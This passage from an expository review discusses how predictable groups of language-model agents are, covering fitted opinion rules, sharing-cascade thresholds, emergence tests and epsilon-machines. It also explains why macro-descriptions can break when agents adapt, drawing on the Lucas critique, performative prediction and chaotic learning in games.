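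The fitted rule also explains why the agents rarely stayed undecided. El and colleagues added a temperature to the rule to control how random the answers are. At high temperatures the average opinion stays near zero, and at low temperatures the community settles into a state where most agents hold firm views. For every model and type of question, the fitted communities were on the low-temperature side of the transition between these two states.

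On mathematics problems, discussion usually made the majority more accurate. When El and colleagues fitted separate weights for correct and incorrect contacts, a correct friendly contact had 11–17% more influence than an incorrect one. The rule leaves out the reasons in the messages, so it cannot show why. A forecaster would already need to know the right answer to use these separate weights.

### How good are the predictions?

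Agents seldom change their minds, so a rule that always predicts "same answer as before" would be right most of the time. El and colleagues therefore score four cases separately, changes and non-changes to each of the two answers, and average the results. By this measure, predicting no change scores exactly 50% one round ahead. The full rule competes with a mean-field rule, in which every agent responds to the average opinion of the whole community and the network doesn't matter. These are the scores on random networks that El and colleagues had not used for fitting:

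| Model and questions | Next round: mean-field | Next round: full rule | All eight rounds: mean-field | All eight rounds: full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, politics | 59.2 | 86.3 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| Gemma, politics | 67.9 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| Qwen, politics | 65.6 | 78.8 | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama, politics | 53.6 | 80.8 | 57.4 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, maths | 65.3 | 85.0 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
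| Gemma, maths | 72.7 | 80.8 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen, maths | 73.4 | 85.2 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Llama, maths | 64.5 | 76.4 | 60.5 | 60.8 |

The full rule predicts the next round much better in every setting. It is also clearly better for GPT-4o-mini when predicting the whole discussion from the initial answers alone, but its lead there is one point or less in three of the eight settings. Knowing who talks to whom therefore helps a lot in predicting the next round, but sometimes adds little when predicting the whole discussion.

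The rule also worked on kinds of networks it had not been fitted to. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 85–98% one round ahead on two kinds of lattice and on networks with a simpler block-like structure, and 60–89% over all eight rounds. El and colleagues also mixed 32 agents running GPT-5.6-sol with 32 running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rule scored 80–82% one round ahead and 67–70% over the whole run, so its success isn't limited to small models.

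Some of the remaining error is probably due to chance. El and colleagues ran each community four times with the same personas, network and question, and the runs often ended differently. When they used the rule to simulate many communities, it reproduced how often each type of outcome occurred, with an average error of about three percentage points for mathematics and five for politics. It overestimated how many agents would repeatedly switch sides, but these errors largely cancelled out at the group level.

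### Two contacts in ten and twenty in a hundred

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) shows that the obvious summary of an agent's surroundings, the fraction of its contacts who have done something, can be badly misleading. The study simulated networks of 1,000 agents running the open model mistral:7b, in which a few agents began by sharing a political post. Whenever more of an agent's contacts shared the post, the model received a prompt with the post, the number of contacts who supported it (m) and the total number of contacts (k), and answered yes or no to sharing it. The agents had no memory.

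Baumann and Starnini also queried the model outside the network, 200 times for each combination of post, m and k, to find the sharing probability f(m, k). With 2 of 10 contacts sharing, the probability was at most 0.01. With 20 of 100 sharing, also 20%, it was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

A rule based on the number of sharing contacts would also fail. This table gives the point at which an agent becomes more likely than not to share, across the four posts:

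| Contacts (k) | Fraction that must share | Number that must share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

As k grows, the required fraction falls and the required number rises, so neither is enough without k.

To predict a whole cascade, Baumann and Starnini first allow for repeated exposure. An agent with m sharing contacts has had m chances to share, so the probability that it has done so is

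F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

If f were 10% at each of five exposures, for example, F would be 41%. They then look for the probability q that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent who shares:

q = ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ wₖ A(k, q).

Here ρ is the fraction of agents who share at the start, and wₖ is the probability that a link leads to an agent with k contacts. A(k, q) is the chance that such an agent eventually shares if each of its other contacts shares with probability q. The calculation starts from q = 0 and repeats until q stops changing. A similar sum over all agents then gives the final size of the cascade.

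This is also a mean-field theory, but it treats agents with different numbers of contacts separately. Its predictions, including the starting fraction at which a small cascade turned into a large one, closely matched the full simulations on three kinds of network.

To test the simpler summary, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses over all values of k, the number of contacts, to get a probability that depended only on m/k. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, this rule predicted that almost any starting fraction would set off a large cascade. In the full simulations, 5.6% to 14.7% of agents had to share at the start for the cascade to reach half the network. The rule failed because only 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, but values of k in that range made up 94% of the average.

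The averaging method's equal weighting of every value of k does not fully explain the errors, because weighting each value by how many agents have it still left an error for every post and network. Measuring the response in one large group, as some earlier researchers did, usually made the predictions worse. If agents responded to the same fraction as in the large group, the post spread from the smallest starting fraction, and if they responded to the same number, it hardly spread.

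A forecaster also can't correct the error with a standard factor, because its direction and size both vary. For a post saying that everybody should have the right to own a gun, an agent with one sharing contact out of three shared with probability 0.82, but the averaged rule gave 0.45. On a sparse network, the rule therefore missed a large cascade, while for the other three posts it predicted too much sharing. On one network, the responses to three posts depended on k to almost the same degree, but the averaging errors were 0.037, 0.073 and 0.113.

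The successful prediction is not very surprising, because the agents' decisions depended only on the post, m and k, so a full table of responses was bound to describe them well. One post still spread slightly earlier than its measured response implied. The failure of the fraction rule is more informative, because it shows that Baumann and Starnini could query any agent as often as they liked and still mispredict the cascade if they summarised the answers badly. In the earlier poll, everyone copied a random member of the whole group, so the total was enough to predict the next total. On an uneven network, the overall share of agents who have posted something is not enough, because it also matters how well connected those agents are.

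A response measured on one set of content can also fail to carry over to new content. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) reports a preregistered mean-field prediction. The prediction used how much weight agents gave to messages and how far they leaned towards an answer on their own, both measured on one set of claims. The message weights carried over to new claims, but the leanings didn't. In one condition, the theory predicted a wrong consensus in 0.1% of runs, but the agents reached one in 75%.

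### When an average agent is good enough

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) asks how to predict when a group of agents will behave like many copies of one average agent. He collects a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from a language model, fits a formula with two to twelve parameters, and uses the formula to simulate the group. Whether this works depends mainly on what the agents see.

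If all agents see the same figure, such as the inflation rate, their individual randomness averages out and the error shrinks with the square root of the population. If each community sees its own version of the figure, the error depends on the number of communities, and adding agents to each one doesn't reduce it. If agents respond only to their neighbours, the error depends on the structure of the network.

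If agents respond nonlinearly, you also can't predict their average response from the average signal alone. Suppose each agent's response is the square of the signal it sees, and half the agents see 1 while the other half see 3. The average signal is 2, and squaring it gives 4, but the average response is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Adding more agents in the same proportions doesn't shrink this gap. There is no gap if the response is linear or if all the agents see the same signal.

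Itkin tested these predictions on responses fitted to the language model DeepSeek, in a simulated economy where households decide how much to work and consume. All five predictions held for consumption, which responded almost linearly, but two failed for work, where the response levelled off. When each household saw its own slightly wrong signal, the error stopped shrinking at 0.018, and the curve of the fitted response implied an error of exactly that size. Itkin found this explanation only after the predictions had failed, but it needed no further fitting.

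Itkin also re-examined a claim by De Marzo, Castellano and García that groups of language-model agents stop reaching consensus above a certain size. In their experiments, an agent that sees everyone's opinion adopts a given opinion with probability

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is that opinion's lead, from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. The next expected lead is tanh(βm). With β = 2, a lead of 0.10 grows to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64, and the group approaches consensus. With β = 0.8, it shrinks to 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05. The dividing line is β = 1 whatever the size of the group, so a size limit can exist only if β itself falls as the group grows.

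For GPT-4o, β did fall, reaching 1 at about 900 agents. The model could still recognise a large majority in a long list of opinions but often missed a narrow one. When Itkin added the totals to the prompt, the decline disappeared, which suggests that the size limit came from the model's difficulty in counting. Difficulty in counting probably doesn't fully explain the effect of group size in other experiments, because Baumann and Starnini's prompt gave mistral:7b the totals and its response still depended on the number of contacts.

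### What produces a Phillips curve?

In an earlier simulation called EconAgent, language-model households decided each month whether to work and how much to consume. The paper reported two familiar economic regularities in the results. One was Okun's law, in which output falls when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. The other was the Phillips curve, in which inflation is lower when unemployment is higher, with a correlation of −0.619.

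Itkin rebuilt the economy and replaced the households with coin tosses. Okun's law still appeared, with a correlation of −0.998, because output in this economy depends almost entirely on the number of people working, so the law essentially relates employment to itself. It would pass a compression test and predict new data, but we can't learn anything from it about how language models behave.

The Phillips curve did depend on behaviour. Itkin tried three ways in which households might produce it:

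| What households respond to | Most negative correlation reached |
|---|---|
| they work more when the price signal rises | −0.80 |
| they change their consumption against the economic cycle | about −0.43 |
| they change their work in response to employment | +0.40 |

Only the first could reach the published value. Itkin then collected decisions from DeepSeek with and without a step in which the model reasoned before answering, and with the inflation figure in either plain or dramatic language. Households fitted to these decisions gave the following correlations:

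| Prompt | Plain wording | Dramatic wording |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | −0.43 ± 0.18 | +0.04 ± 0.21 |
| Reasoning | −0.73 ± 0.10 | −0.66 ± 0.12 |

Reasoning made the Phillips curve much stronger, and wording made little difference once the model reasoned. The fitted households received the same numerical inputs in all four cases, so the change must come from the model's decisions.

The match with the published −0.619 is weaker evidence. Itkin never fitted the formula to that number, but related models gave −0.78 and −0.84 with the same reasoning prompt. The correlation also depended on population size. With a short prompt and no reasoning, it strengthened from −0.34 for 20 households to −0.61 for 500. The experiment is good evidence about what strengthens the Phillips curve in this economy, but not about how strong the curve should be.

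Replacing AI agents with simple models doesn't always reproduce the group's behavior. Itkin fitted simple traders to decisions by DeepSeek and GPT-4o to reproduce the unusually frequent large price changes in TwinMarket, a simulated stock market. The large changes appeared only when Itkin increased how strongly trades moved prices, which couldn't be inferred from the decisions.

### Testing for structure beyond individual agents

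A group might be predictable only because each of its members is predictable. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents were predictable beyond this. Each agent guessed a number, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding five, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot, so the agents need to respond differently from one another.

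Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the first received only the rules, those in the second also had personas, and those in the third had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One test used Ψ, which compares how well a macro-variable, here the group's error, predicts its own future with how well the individual parts predict it. Another test measured whether two agents' guesses together gave information about the pair's future that neither guess gave on its own.

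Both measures were above zero on average in all three conditions, after comparison with shuffled data and corrections for small samples. But only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the first test at the usual 5% threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. The combined result was highly significant because the test pools weak evidence from many groups. It is evidence of some group-level structure across the experiment, but it doesn't show which groups had it.

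The instruction to think about others made a clearer difference. That was the only condition in which the current guesses of three agents carried significantly more information about the group's next error than chance would explain. But three agents predicted this error hardly any better than the best pair among them. Riedl suggests this is because the agents were all responding to the same feedback. This looks more like the mean-field behaviour of Itkin's households than a complicated division of labour.

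Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Groups did better when their agents had both shared information and information available only by considering two of them together, but neither kind predicted success by itself.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, cite these experiments as confirming emergence. They argue that a group's behaviour should count as emergent only if the agents jointly carry relevant information that none carries alone. This standard is useful because a group can fail to meet it, but the complete calculation is impractical for six or more agents. Riedl's tests covered only pairs and triplets, so they could have missed structure in larger subgroups. The tests also don't check for closure, which a positive Ψ doesn't guarantee.

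### Epsilon-machines for simulated populations

A more direct approach, from computational mechanics, is to record a group's behaviour and reconstruct its causal states. Garrone (2025) did this in *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity* for a simulation of elderly people and their caregivers. The agents followed programmed rules and didn't use language models.

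The results depended heavily on how Garrone turned measurements into symbols. When Garrone sorted values of walkability (how easily people can get around on foot) into five equally common ranges, the epsilon-machine had one causal state, so its predictions didn't depend on the past. When each symbol instead recorded the order of three or four successive values, such as "lowest, highest, middle", the machine had 12 to 20 states and a statistical complexity of about 3.3 to 3.6 bits.

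Garrone concludes that the first coding had hidden real memory in the simulation. That may be right, but the second coding also creates memory, because successive symbols share all but one of their values. With three values per symbol, if the last two values in one symbol are rising, the first two in the next must be rising too. Only three of the six possible orders can therefore follow any given order, even if the data are random. Applying the same coding to shuffled data would show how many of the states come from the simulation.

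*Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models* (Garrone, 2025) adds a second method to describe how the agents differ at a given time. The approach assumes that the statistics of the recorded sequences don't change, and it ignores who interacts with whom.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an epsilon-machine for a population of language-model agents. The closest work is *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which extracts small finite-state machines from records of agents' actions and uses them to predict the next step and detect likely failures. These machines describe how agents carry out tasks by recording which step directly follows which. They don't group whole histories of a population by what those histories predict, as an epsilon-machine would.

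*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) mentions some obstacles to using information-theoretic measures in such populations. Researchers have to decide how to represent text, estimate probabilities over a huge range of possible outputs, and handle many agents in long conversations. A very coarse description would avoid most of these problems. El and colleagues' data include 1,600 runs on mathematics problems for each model. Recording only whether the group favoured one answer, favoured the other or was split would give nine readings per run, or 14,400 for each model. This might be enough data, because there are only 27 possible histories of three readings. However, the agents' opinions became firmer over the eight rounds, and standard reconstruction methods assume there are no such trends.

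### Judging the descriptions by the three accounts

A description passes Dennett's test if it saves more bits than it takes to write down. Baumann and Starnini's response table has about 10,000 probabilities for each post, which would take 40,000 bits at only four bits each. Recording which of 1,000 agents ended up sharing takes 1,000 bits, so the table can't compress a single cascade. It could start to save bits after 40 cascades at the earliest, and they ran about 3,600 for each post. A formula for the response might be far shorter, but Baumann and Starnini leave open whether the response is regular enough for one.

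El and colleagues' rule is more compact, although it also needs weights for the personas and questions. Their accuracy scores don't measure how many bits the rule would save. The scores are designed to give extra weight to rare changes of opinion, while much of a code's saving would come from most opinions staying the same.

These descriptions pass Ladyman and Ross's redundancy condition more easily than gliders do. The cell rule of the Game of Life is so short that it can make the glider description redundant if the test measures only program length. Here the detailed rule is a language model. Mistral:7b has about seven billion parameters, and running it takes far more computation than looking up a probability in a table. The group-level descriptions are therefore simpler in both length and computation. Okun's law in EconAgent, however, is redundant, because anyone who knows how the program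 calculates output already has the law.

Ladyman and Ross also require a real pattern to be projectible, so it matters what counts as a new case. El and colleagues' rule worked for new questions and networks, and Baumann and Starnini's table should work for any similar network whose values of k it covers. In both experiments, the researchers chose the questions or posts and kept the instructions fixed. Baumann and Starnini used a single prompt and four posts, and they didn't test whether rewording a post would change the response.

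Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) say in *Conversable Complexity* that researchers should attribute a result to the group only if it survives changes to incidental details of the set-up. Itkin's Phillips curve survives changes in wording when the model reasons, but without reasoning, more dramatic wording removes the correlation.

Nobody has directly tested whether El and colleagues' list of answers is closed. Such a test should be possible, because their agents remember only the latest messages. Researchers could save two sets of messages that express the same answers for different reasons, run the next round many times from each, and compare the results. If the next answers differed systematically, the list would not be closed, because the reasons would also affect what the agents answer next.

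Agents in everyday use often have memories, which makes closure harder to achieve. Itkin gave DeepSeek controlled histories of past interactions and measured how far each interaction shifted its attitude. The current interaction had a weight of 0.27, and earlier ones had 47% of that weight, which faded within a few steps. A description of current opinions alone would therefore miss something that affects the next ones. Including the last few interactions might be enough for this model, but Itkin didn't test agents that store notes for weeks or learn from their past actions.

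## Why can a pattern fail when the components change?

The previous section's descriptions of AI groups came from agents that responded in a fixed way while researchers measured them. In practice, engineers retrain and replace agents, and some agents learn from experience. Component adaptation is any such change in how the parts of a system respond. It can leave a macro-description intact, change its numbers or make it fail. The earlier three-state chain shows all three outcomes.

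The chain moved to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) from state 1, (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) from state 2 and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) from state 3. With state 1 as A and states 2 and 3 merged into B, the description was closed because the chain moved from B to A with probability 0.3 whether it was in state 2 or state 3.

| Change | Exit from 2 | Exit from 3 | Effect on the A/B description |
|---|---|---|---|
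| Row 2 becomes (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 | none |
| Both exit probabilities rise to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | still closed, but with a new law |
| Row 3 becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.6 | no longer closed |

With the new row 2, the chain spends 11% of its time in state 2, down from 17%. Someone who records only A and B cannot detect this change. But merging states 1 and 3 also gave a closed description of the original chain, and someone using that description will notice the change, because the chance of staying in state 2 for another tick falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Whether an adaptation matters therefore depends on which macro-description someone is using.

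If both exit probabilities rise to 0.4, the chain spends 67% of its time in A instead of 60%. An observer using the old law will expect 30 exits per hundred ticks in B but see about 40. The observer can easily repair the law because only one number is wrong. Replacing one language model with another can have a similar effect. El and colleagues used the same rule for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma in political discussions, but the weight of a friendly contact was 3.00 for one and 0.99 for the other.

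The new row 3 disrupts the pattern more, because the chance of leaving B now depends on whether the chain is in state 2 or state 3, which the macro-description leaves out. This chance is 45% at the first opportunity after entering B, 43.6% at the second and 43.1% at the third, and it keeps falling towards 42.7%. Each length of stay in B is therefore a separate causal state, so the record of As and Bs now has infinitely many causal states instead of two.

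An observer could easily mistake this for a mere change of law. They would see exits in 44% of the ticks spent in B and replace 0.3 with 0.44. Telling 45% from 43.6% would take roughly ten thousand examples of each. But the 44% depends on how the chain divides its time between states 2 and 3. If row 1 later becomes (0.8, 0.02, 0.18), the chain will usually enter B through state 3, and the chance of leaving at the first opportunity will rise to 57%. In the original chain, the same change to row 1 would not have affected the macro-description.

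### A model that covers only what its controller does

A description can also fail when the agent's behaviour changes but the environment doesn't. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single hidden bit. An agent can reset the bit, which sets it by a fair coin toss, or hold it, which leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that has a fixed probability of being wrong, say 10%.

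If the agent resets the bit and reads a 1, the chance that the bit is 1 is 90%. If the agent then holds and reads another 1, the chance rises to 98.8%, and after a third 1 it is 99.9%. Each further 1 multiplies the odds by nine, so the belief never stops changing, and each belief gives a slightly different probability for the next reading. A model that predicts the readings for every possible sequence of actions therefore needs infinitely many causal states.

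Baltieri and colleagues then connect this environment to a simple controller. It resets the bit, holds it once, holds it a second time only if the reading after the first hold was 1, and then starts again. The actions and readings together form a process with just five causal states:

| Situation | Next action | Chance that the bit is now 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle complete | reset | no longer matters | 50% |
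| Reset, read 1 | hold | 90% | 82% |
| Reset, read 0 | hold | 10% | 18% |
| Read 1, then 1 | hold | 98.8% | 89% |
| Read 0, then 1 | hold | 50% | 50% |

One can also model the environment alone but restrict the model to actions that the controller might take. This restricted model has six states, the five above and a failure state. The model enters the failure state when it is given an action that the controller would never take at that point, and it stays there. Baltieri and colleagues prove that each of the other states in a restricted model is a group of the joint process's causal states. A restricted model can therefore have at most one more state than the joint process, however complicated the environment is.

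Entering the failure state means that the model has no prediction, not that the action would go badly. Suppose a second environment is identical to the first except that the hidden bit flips on every third hold in a row. The controller never holds three times in a row, so both environments produce the same records with the same probabilities. Their restricted models are therefore identical, and no quantity of these records would be enough to tell the environments apart. If the controller then learns to hold a third time after reading 1, 1 and 1, the next reading will be 1 with a probability of 90% in the original environment and 10% in the second.

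As with the earlier device with two hidden settings, the mechanism can be simple even though there are infinitely many causal states. The difficulty is that the old records fit many other mechanisms equally well.

Baltieri and colleagues assume that the controller stays the same, so the point about learning is an inference from their result, though it seems safe. For example, a thousand recorded negotiations between AI agents in which no agent walks away might support a compact and accurate model, but they would contain no evidence about how the other agents respond once one of them learns to walk away. The regularity is projectible in Ladyman and Ross's sense, but only to further negotiations between agents that behave as before.

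### The Lucas critique

Economists encountered this problem when they advised governments. They fitted equations to past data, in the general form

next state = F(current state, policy, θ, random shocks),

where θ is a list of numbers, such as how strongly investment responds to taxes. To evaluate a new policy, they put it into the equation and kept θ the same. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that θ reflects the decisions of people and firms, who base those decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations and therefore changes θ. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a policy nobody had tried.

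One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. If the credit is permanent, next year's equipment will be cheap too, so firms have no reason to hurry. If it is about to end, they have a strong reason to buy now. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on raises the amount of equipment that firms want in proportion to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d).

Here r is the cost of capital, d is the share of equipment that wears out each year, p is the chance that a credit now in force will continue next year, and q is the chance that one will start next year if there is none now. Lucas takes r = 0.14 and d = 0.15.

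| What firms expect | p | q | Value of the formula | Compared with a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once introduced, the credit is permanent | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| On for one year, then off for five on average | 0 | 0.2 | 1.31 | 4.5 times |
| On every other year | 0 | 1 | 1.99 | 6.9 times |

Earlier estimates by Hall and Jorgenson treated every credit as permanent, so they could have been several times too low for a temporary one. Lucas's model assumes that firms adjust within a year, and he notes that the ratio would probably be smaller if they took longer.

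He applied the same reasoning to the Phillips curve, here in the form that higher inflation goes with higher output. Sellers see the price of their own product before they know the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller partly mistakes this for higher demand for their own product and produces more. So

extra output = s × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose s is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In years when inflation is 4%, output will be 1% above its trend. A government might conclude that it can keep output this high by holding inflation at 4%, but the gain disappears once people expect 4%. The slope s can also change, because it is proportional to the share of unpredictable price variation that comes from individual markets. If that share is one half and the general price level becomes three times as volatile, its variance rises ninefold and the share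 falls to one tenth.

In both examples the equation keeps its form while its numbers change, as when both exit probabilities in the chain rise to 0.4. But here the policy that the equation was supposed to help evaluate changes the numbers. Lucas was optimistic about forecasting the effects of policies that follow a stable, well-understood rule, because economists can work out how people who know the rule will respond. He saw no reason to expect accurate forecasts for improvised policies.

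### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A forecast can have the same effect as a policy if enough people act on it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends on the forecast without sudden jumps. A graph of the outcome against the forecast must then meet the diagonal at some point, where the two are equal.

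However, forecasters may not be able to find that point. Suppose a service publishes a forecast f of next week's price for some product, and selling agents bring more stock to market when the forecast is high. Let the resulting price be

price = 100 − k(f − 100),

where k measures how strongly the agents respond. A forecast of 100 is correct for every k. But suppose the service starts at 110 and always uses the latest price as its next forecast:

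| Strength of response | First forecast | Prices in the following weeks |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.8 | 110 | 92, 106.4, 94.9, 104.1, … |
| k = 1.25 | 110 | 87.5, 115.6, 80.5, 124.4, … |

With k = 0.8 the errors shrink, and with k = 1.25 they grow. If k rises as more agents subscribe, the service could become accurate, attract more subscribers, and then become useless because the higher k makes its errors grow.

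*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result for machine-learning models repeatedly retrained on the data the previous version produced. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. For suitable measures of error, retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. For the forecasting service, this means k must be below 1.

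If agents' response to a forecast jumps suddenly, there may be no stable model. Suppose every agent floods the market whenever the forecast probability of a high price is at least one half, and holds back otherwise. A forecast of 1 then produces a low price, a forecast of 0 produces a high one, and retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever. Jumps like this seem more likely when many agents run the same model and therefore share a threshold.

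Forecasts can also come true because people act on them. If traders buy when the forecast is high, the price might be 100 + 0.9(f − 100), where f is the forecast. A forecast of 110 would then produce a price of 109. The forecaster would look accurate, although the price would have been 100 if nobody had read the forecast. A well-known example is the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites MacKenzie and Millo's finding that the formula "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved.

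Success in betting is a weaker test of whether a pattern is real when predictions influence the outcome, since a bettor can then win without having discovered anything. A wrong prediction can even score better than a correct one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts the chance that a coin lands heads, and that chance shifts towards the prediction. With one choice of numbers, a prediction of 72.2% is exactly right, because the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. A prediction of 75% produces heads only 72.5% of the time, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.2000 compared with 0.2006, because it makes the coin less random. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

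Conversely, a prediction can match the outcome it brings about and still have the largest possible error. If an event always happens with exactly the probability that a forecaster announces, a forecast of 50% is correct but makes the event as unpredictable as a coin toss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that this can happen more generally.

In their basic theory, Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model twice produces the same distribution of data both times. Learning agents are likely to violate this assumption. The selling agents satisfy it while k is constant, but not while they are learning how far to trust the forecast.

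### Learners that adapt to each other

Learning agents can become unpredictable even without outside forecasts or policies. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who repeatedly play rock–paper–scissors. Each player chooses moves at random with certain frequencies and gradually adjusts them by a fixed rule:

growth rate of a move's frequency = that move's average payoff − the player's overall average payoff.

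A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In a tie, one player gains a small amount e and the other loses it. If e is 0, the frequencies follow regular paths. If e is positive, some starting points lead to chaos, and small differences grow exponentially. This table gives the growth rate of small differences, multiplied by 1,000, when the first player starts by playing rock half the time and paper between 1% and 5% of the time:

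| Tie payoff e | 1% paper | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 49.0 | 35.3 | 16.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 28.1 | 12.1 | 0.2 |

The true values in the top row are all zero, so figures of about 1 or less are only numerical error. With e = 0.25, starting with 3% paper leads to chaos and starting with 4% doesn't. At the highest rate in the table, an error doubles about every 11 units of time, so measuring the players' frequencies ten times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 37 units.

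One coarse regularity persists despite the chaos. Over the long run, both players earn on average what they would earn at the game's Nash equilibrium, where each plays every move a third of the time and neither could gain by changing strategy alone. An observer who cares only about long-run average payoffs can therefore ignore the chaos, though it still matters for predicting how often each move will be played next week.

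Sato and colleagues also explain why adaptation might remove regularities. If one player's learning follows a regular path, an opponent who can extrapolate that path will exploit it. They conjecture, without proof, that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either settle at the equilibrium or become chaotic, since neither leaves anything to exploit. They say the outcome is unclear when both players can extrapolate.

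Sato and Crutchfield (2003), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived equations of this type from simple reinforcement learners, which know nothing about the game and only remember how well each action has paid. After each round, an agent updates its memory Qᵢ of action i and then chooses actions with probabilities xᵢ:

new Qᵢ = old Qᵢ + reward − a × old Qᵢ

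xᵢ = e^(bQᵢ) / Σ e^(bQⱼ)

The number a is the rate of forgetting, and b is how strongly past rewards affect choices. If learning is very slow compared with play, these rules lead to

growth rate of xᵢ = b × (average payoff of i − overall average payoff) + a × Σ xⱼ log(xⱼ/xᵢ).

With a = 0 and b = 1, this is the rule Sato and colleagues used. The last term comes from forgetting and pulls the agent back towards choosing all actions equally often. Even slight forgetting, with a = 0.01, changes the long-run behaviour. Some pairs of agents settle into repeating cycles, others reach the equilibrium, and a significant share of the payoff settings still produce chaos.

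Larger groups seem harder to predict. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied learning in games with randomly chosen payoffs and many possible actions. They found that the range of settings in which learning settles to a fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

Average payoffs can also fall below their equilibrium level. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) describes agents whose interests largely coincide but who learn in steps of a fixed size. Their behaviour can become chaotic too, and their average payoffs are lower because they keep failing to coordinate.

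All these learners follow simple formulas, so the results show that group behaviour can be unpredictable even when the agents and the game are simple. Language-model agents can reason about one another and change their approach completely after a single message, so they might settle into stable behaviour sooner or be even less predictable.

### Can learning become part of the state?

A natural reply is that if the agents change according to some rule, an observer can include whatever is changing in the description of the state. The law of the enlarged system then stays the same, and methods that assume unchanging statistics may apply again. In Sato and Crutchfield's equations, for example, each player's frequencies change, but the rule that changes them doesn't. Four numbers describe the whole state, two for each player.

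The reply is correct in principle, but the enlarged state can have a very large number of possible values. Suppose 32 agents each answer yes or no. If the agents are interchangeable, the number of yeses is a sufficient summary, with 33 possible values. Now suppose each agent has also learned one of ten levels of trust in the others. Each agent is then in one of 20 conditions, and even if an observer records only how many agents are in each condition, there are about 48 trillion possible sets of counts.

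The amount of data needed grows in a similar way. Sato and colleagues estimate that once the state has more than about five dimensions, a player would need an enormous amount of data to extrapolate an opponent's learning. Each player adds two dimensions in rock–paper–scissors or a similar game, so two players have four dimensions and three have six. If an observer divides each dimension into ten ranges, there are 10,000 combinations for two players, a million for three and 10²⁰ for ten.

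A fixed law also doesn't guarantee stationary statistics. If agents learn something once and never forget it, the early stages of learning never recur. A single record, however long, contains only one example of each stage, so an observer would need records of many separate groups that started in the same way. In chaotic cases, the precision of measurements limits how far ahead anyone can predict, even with the exact law and unlimited data.

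Economists had already tried a version of this reply when Lucas wrote. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott let θ drift by a random step each period. This method forecast well in the short term because it gave more weight to recent data. But the steps accumulate without limit. If a typical step is 1%, the typical drift is 10% after 100 periods and 100% after 10,000. Lucas thought that much of the real drift came from people adapting to changes in what they were trying to predict, rather than from chance. A model that treats such drift as random can track it but can't predict the effect of a new policy. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes a similar point about machine learning. Dynamic models are not a remedy by themselves, because the models that Lucas criticised were already dynamic.

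The reply fails altogether when the learning rule changes. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) acknowledges that real players would probably change their learning strategy during a game, or "learn how to learn". An engineer might also replace an agent with a new model that learns differently, or give it a tool that no agent in the records had. The observer then has no data on the new part of the state, just as the data behind the six-state model included no third hold.

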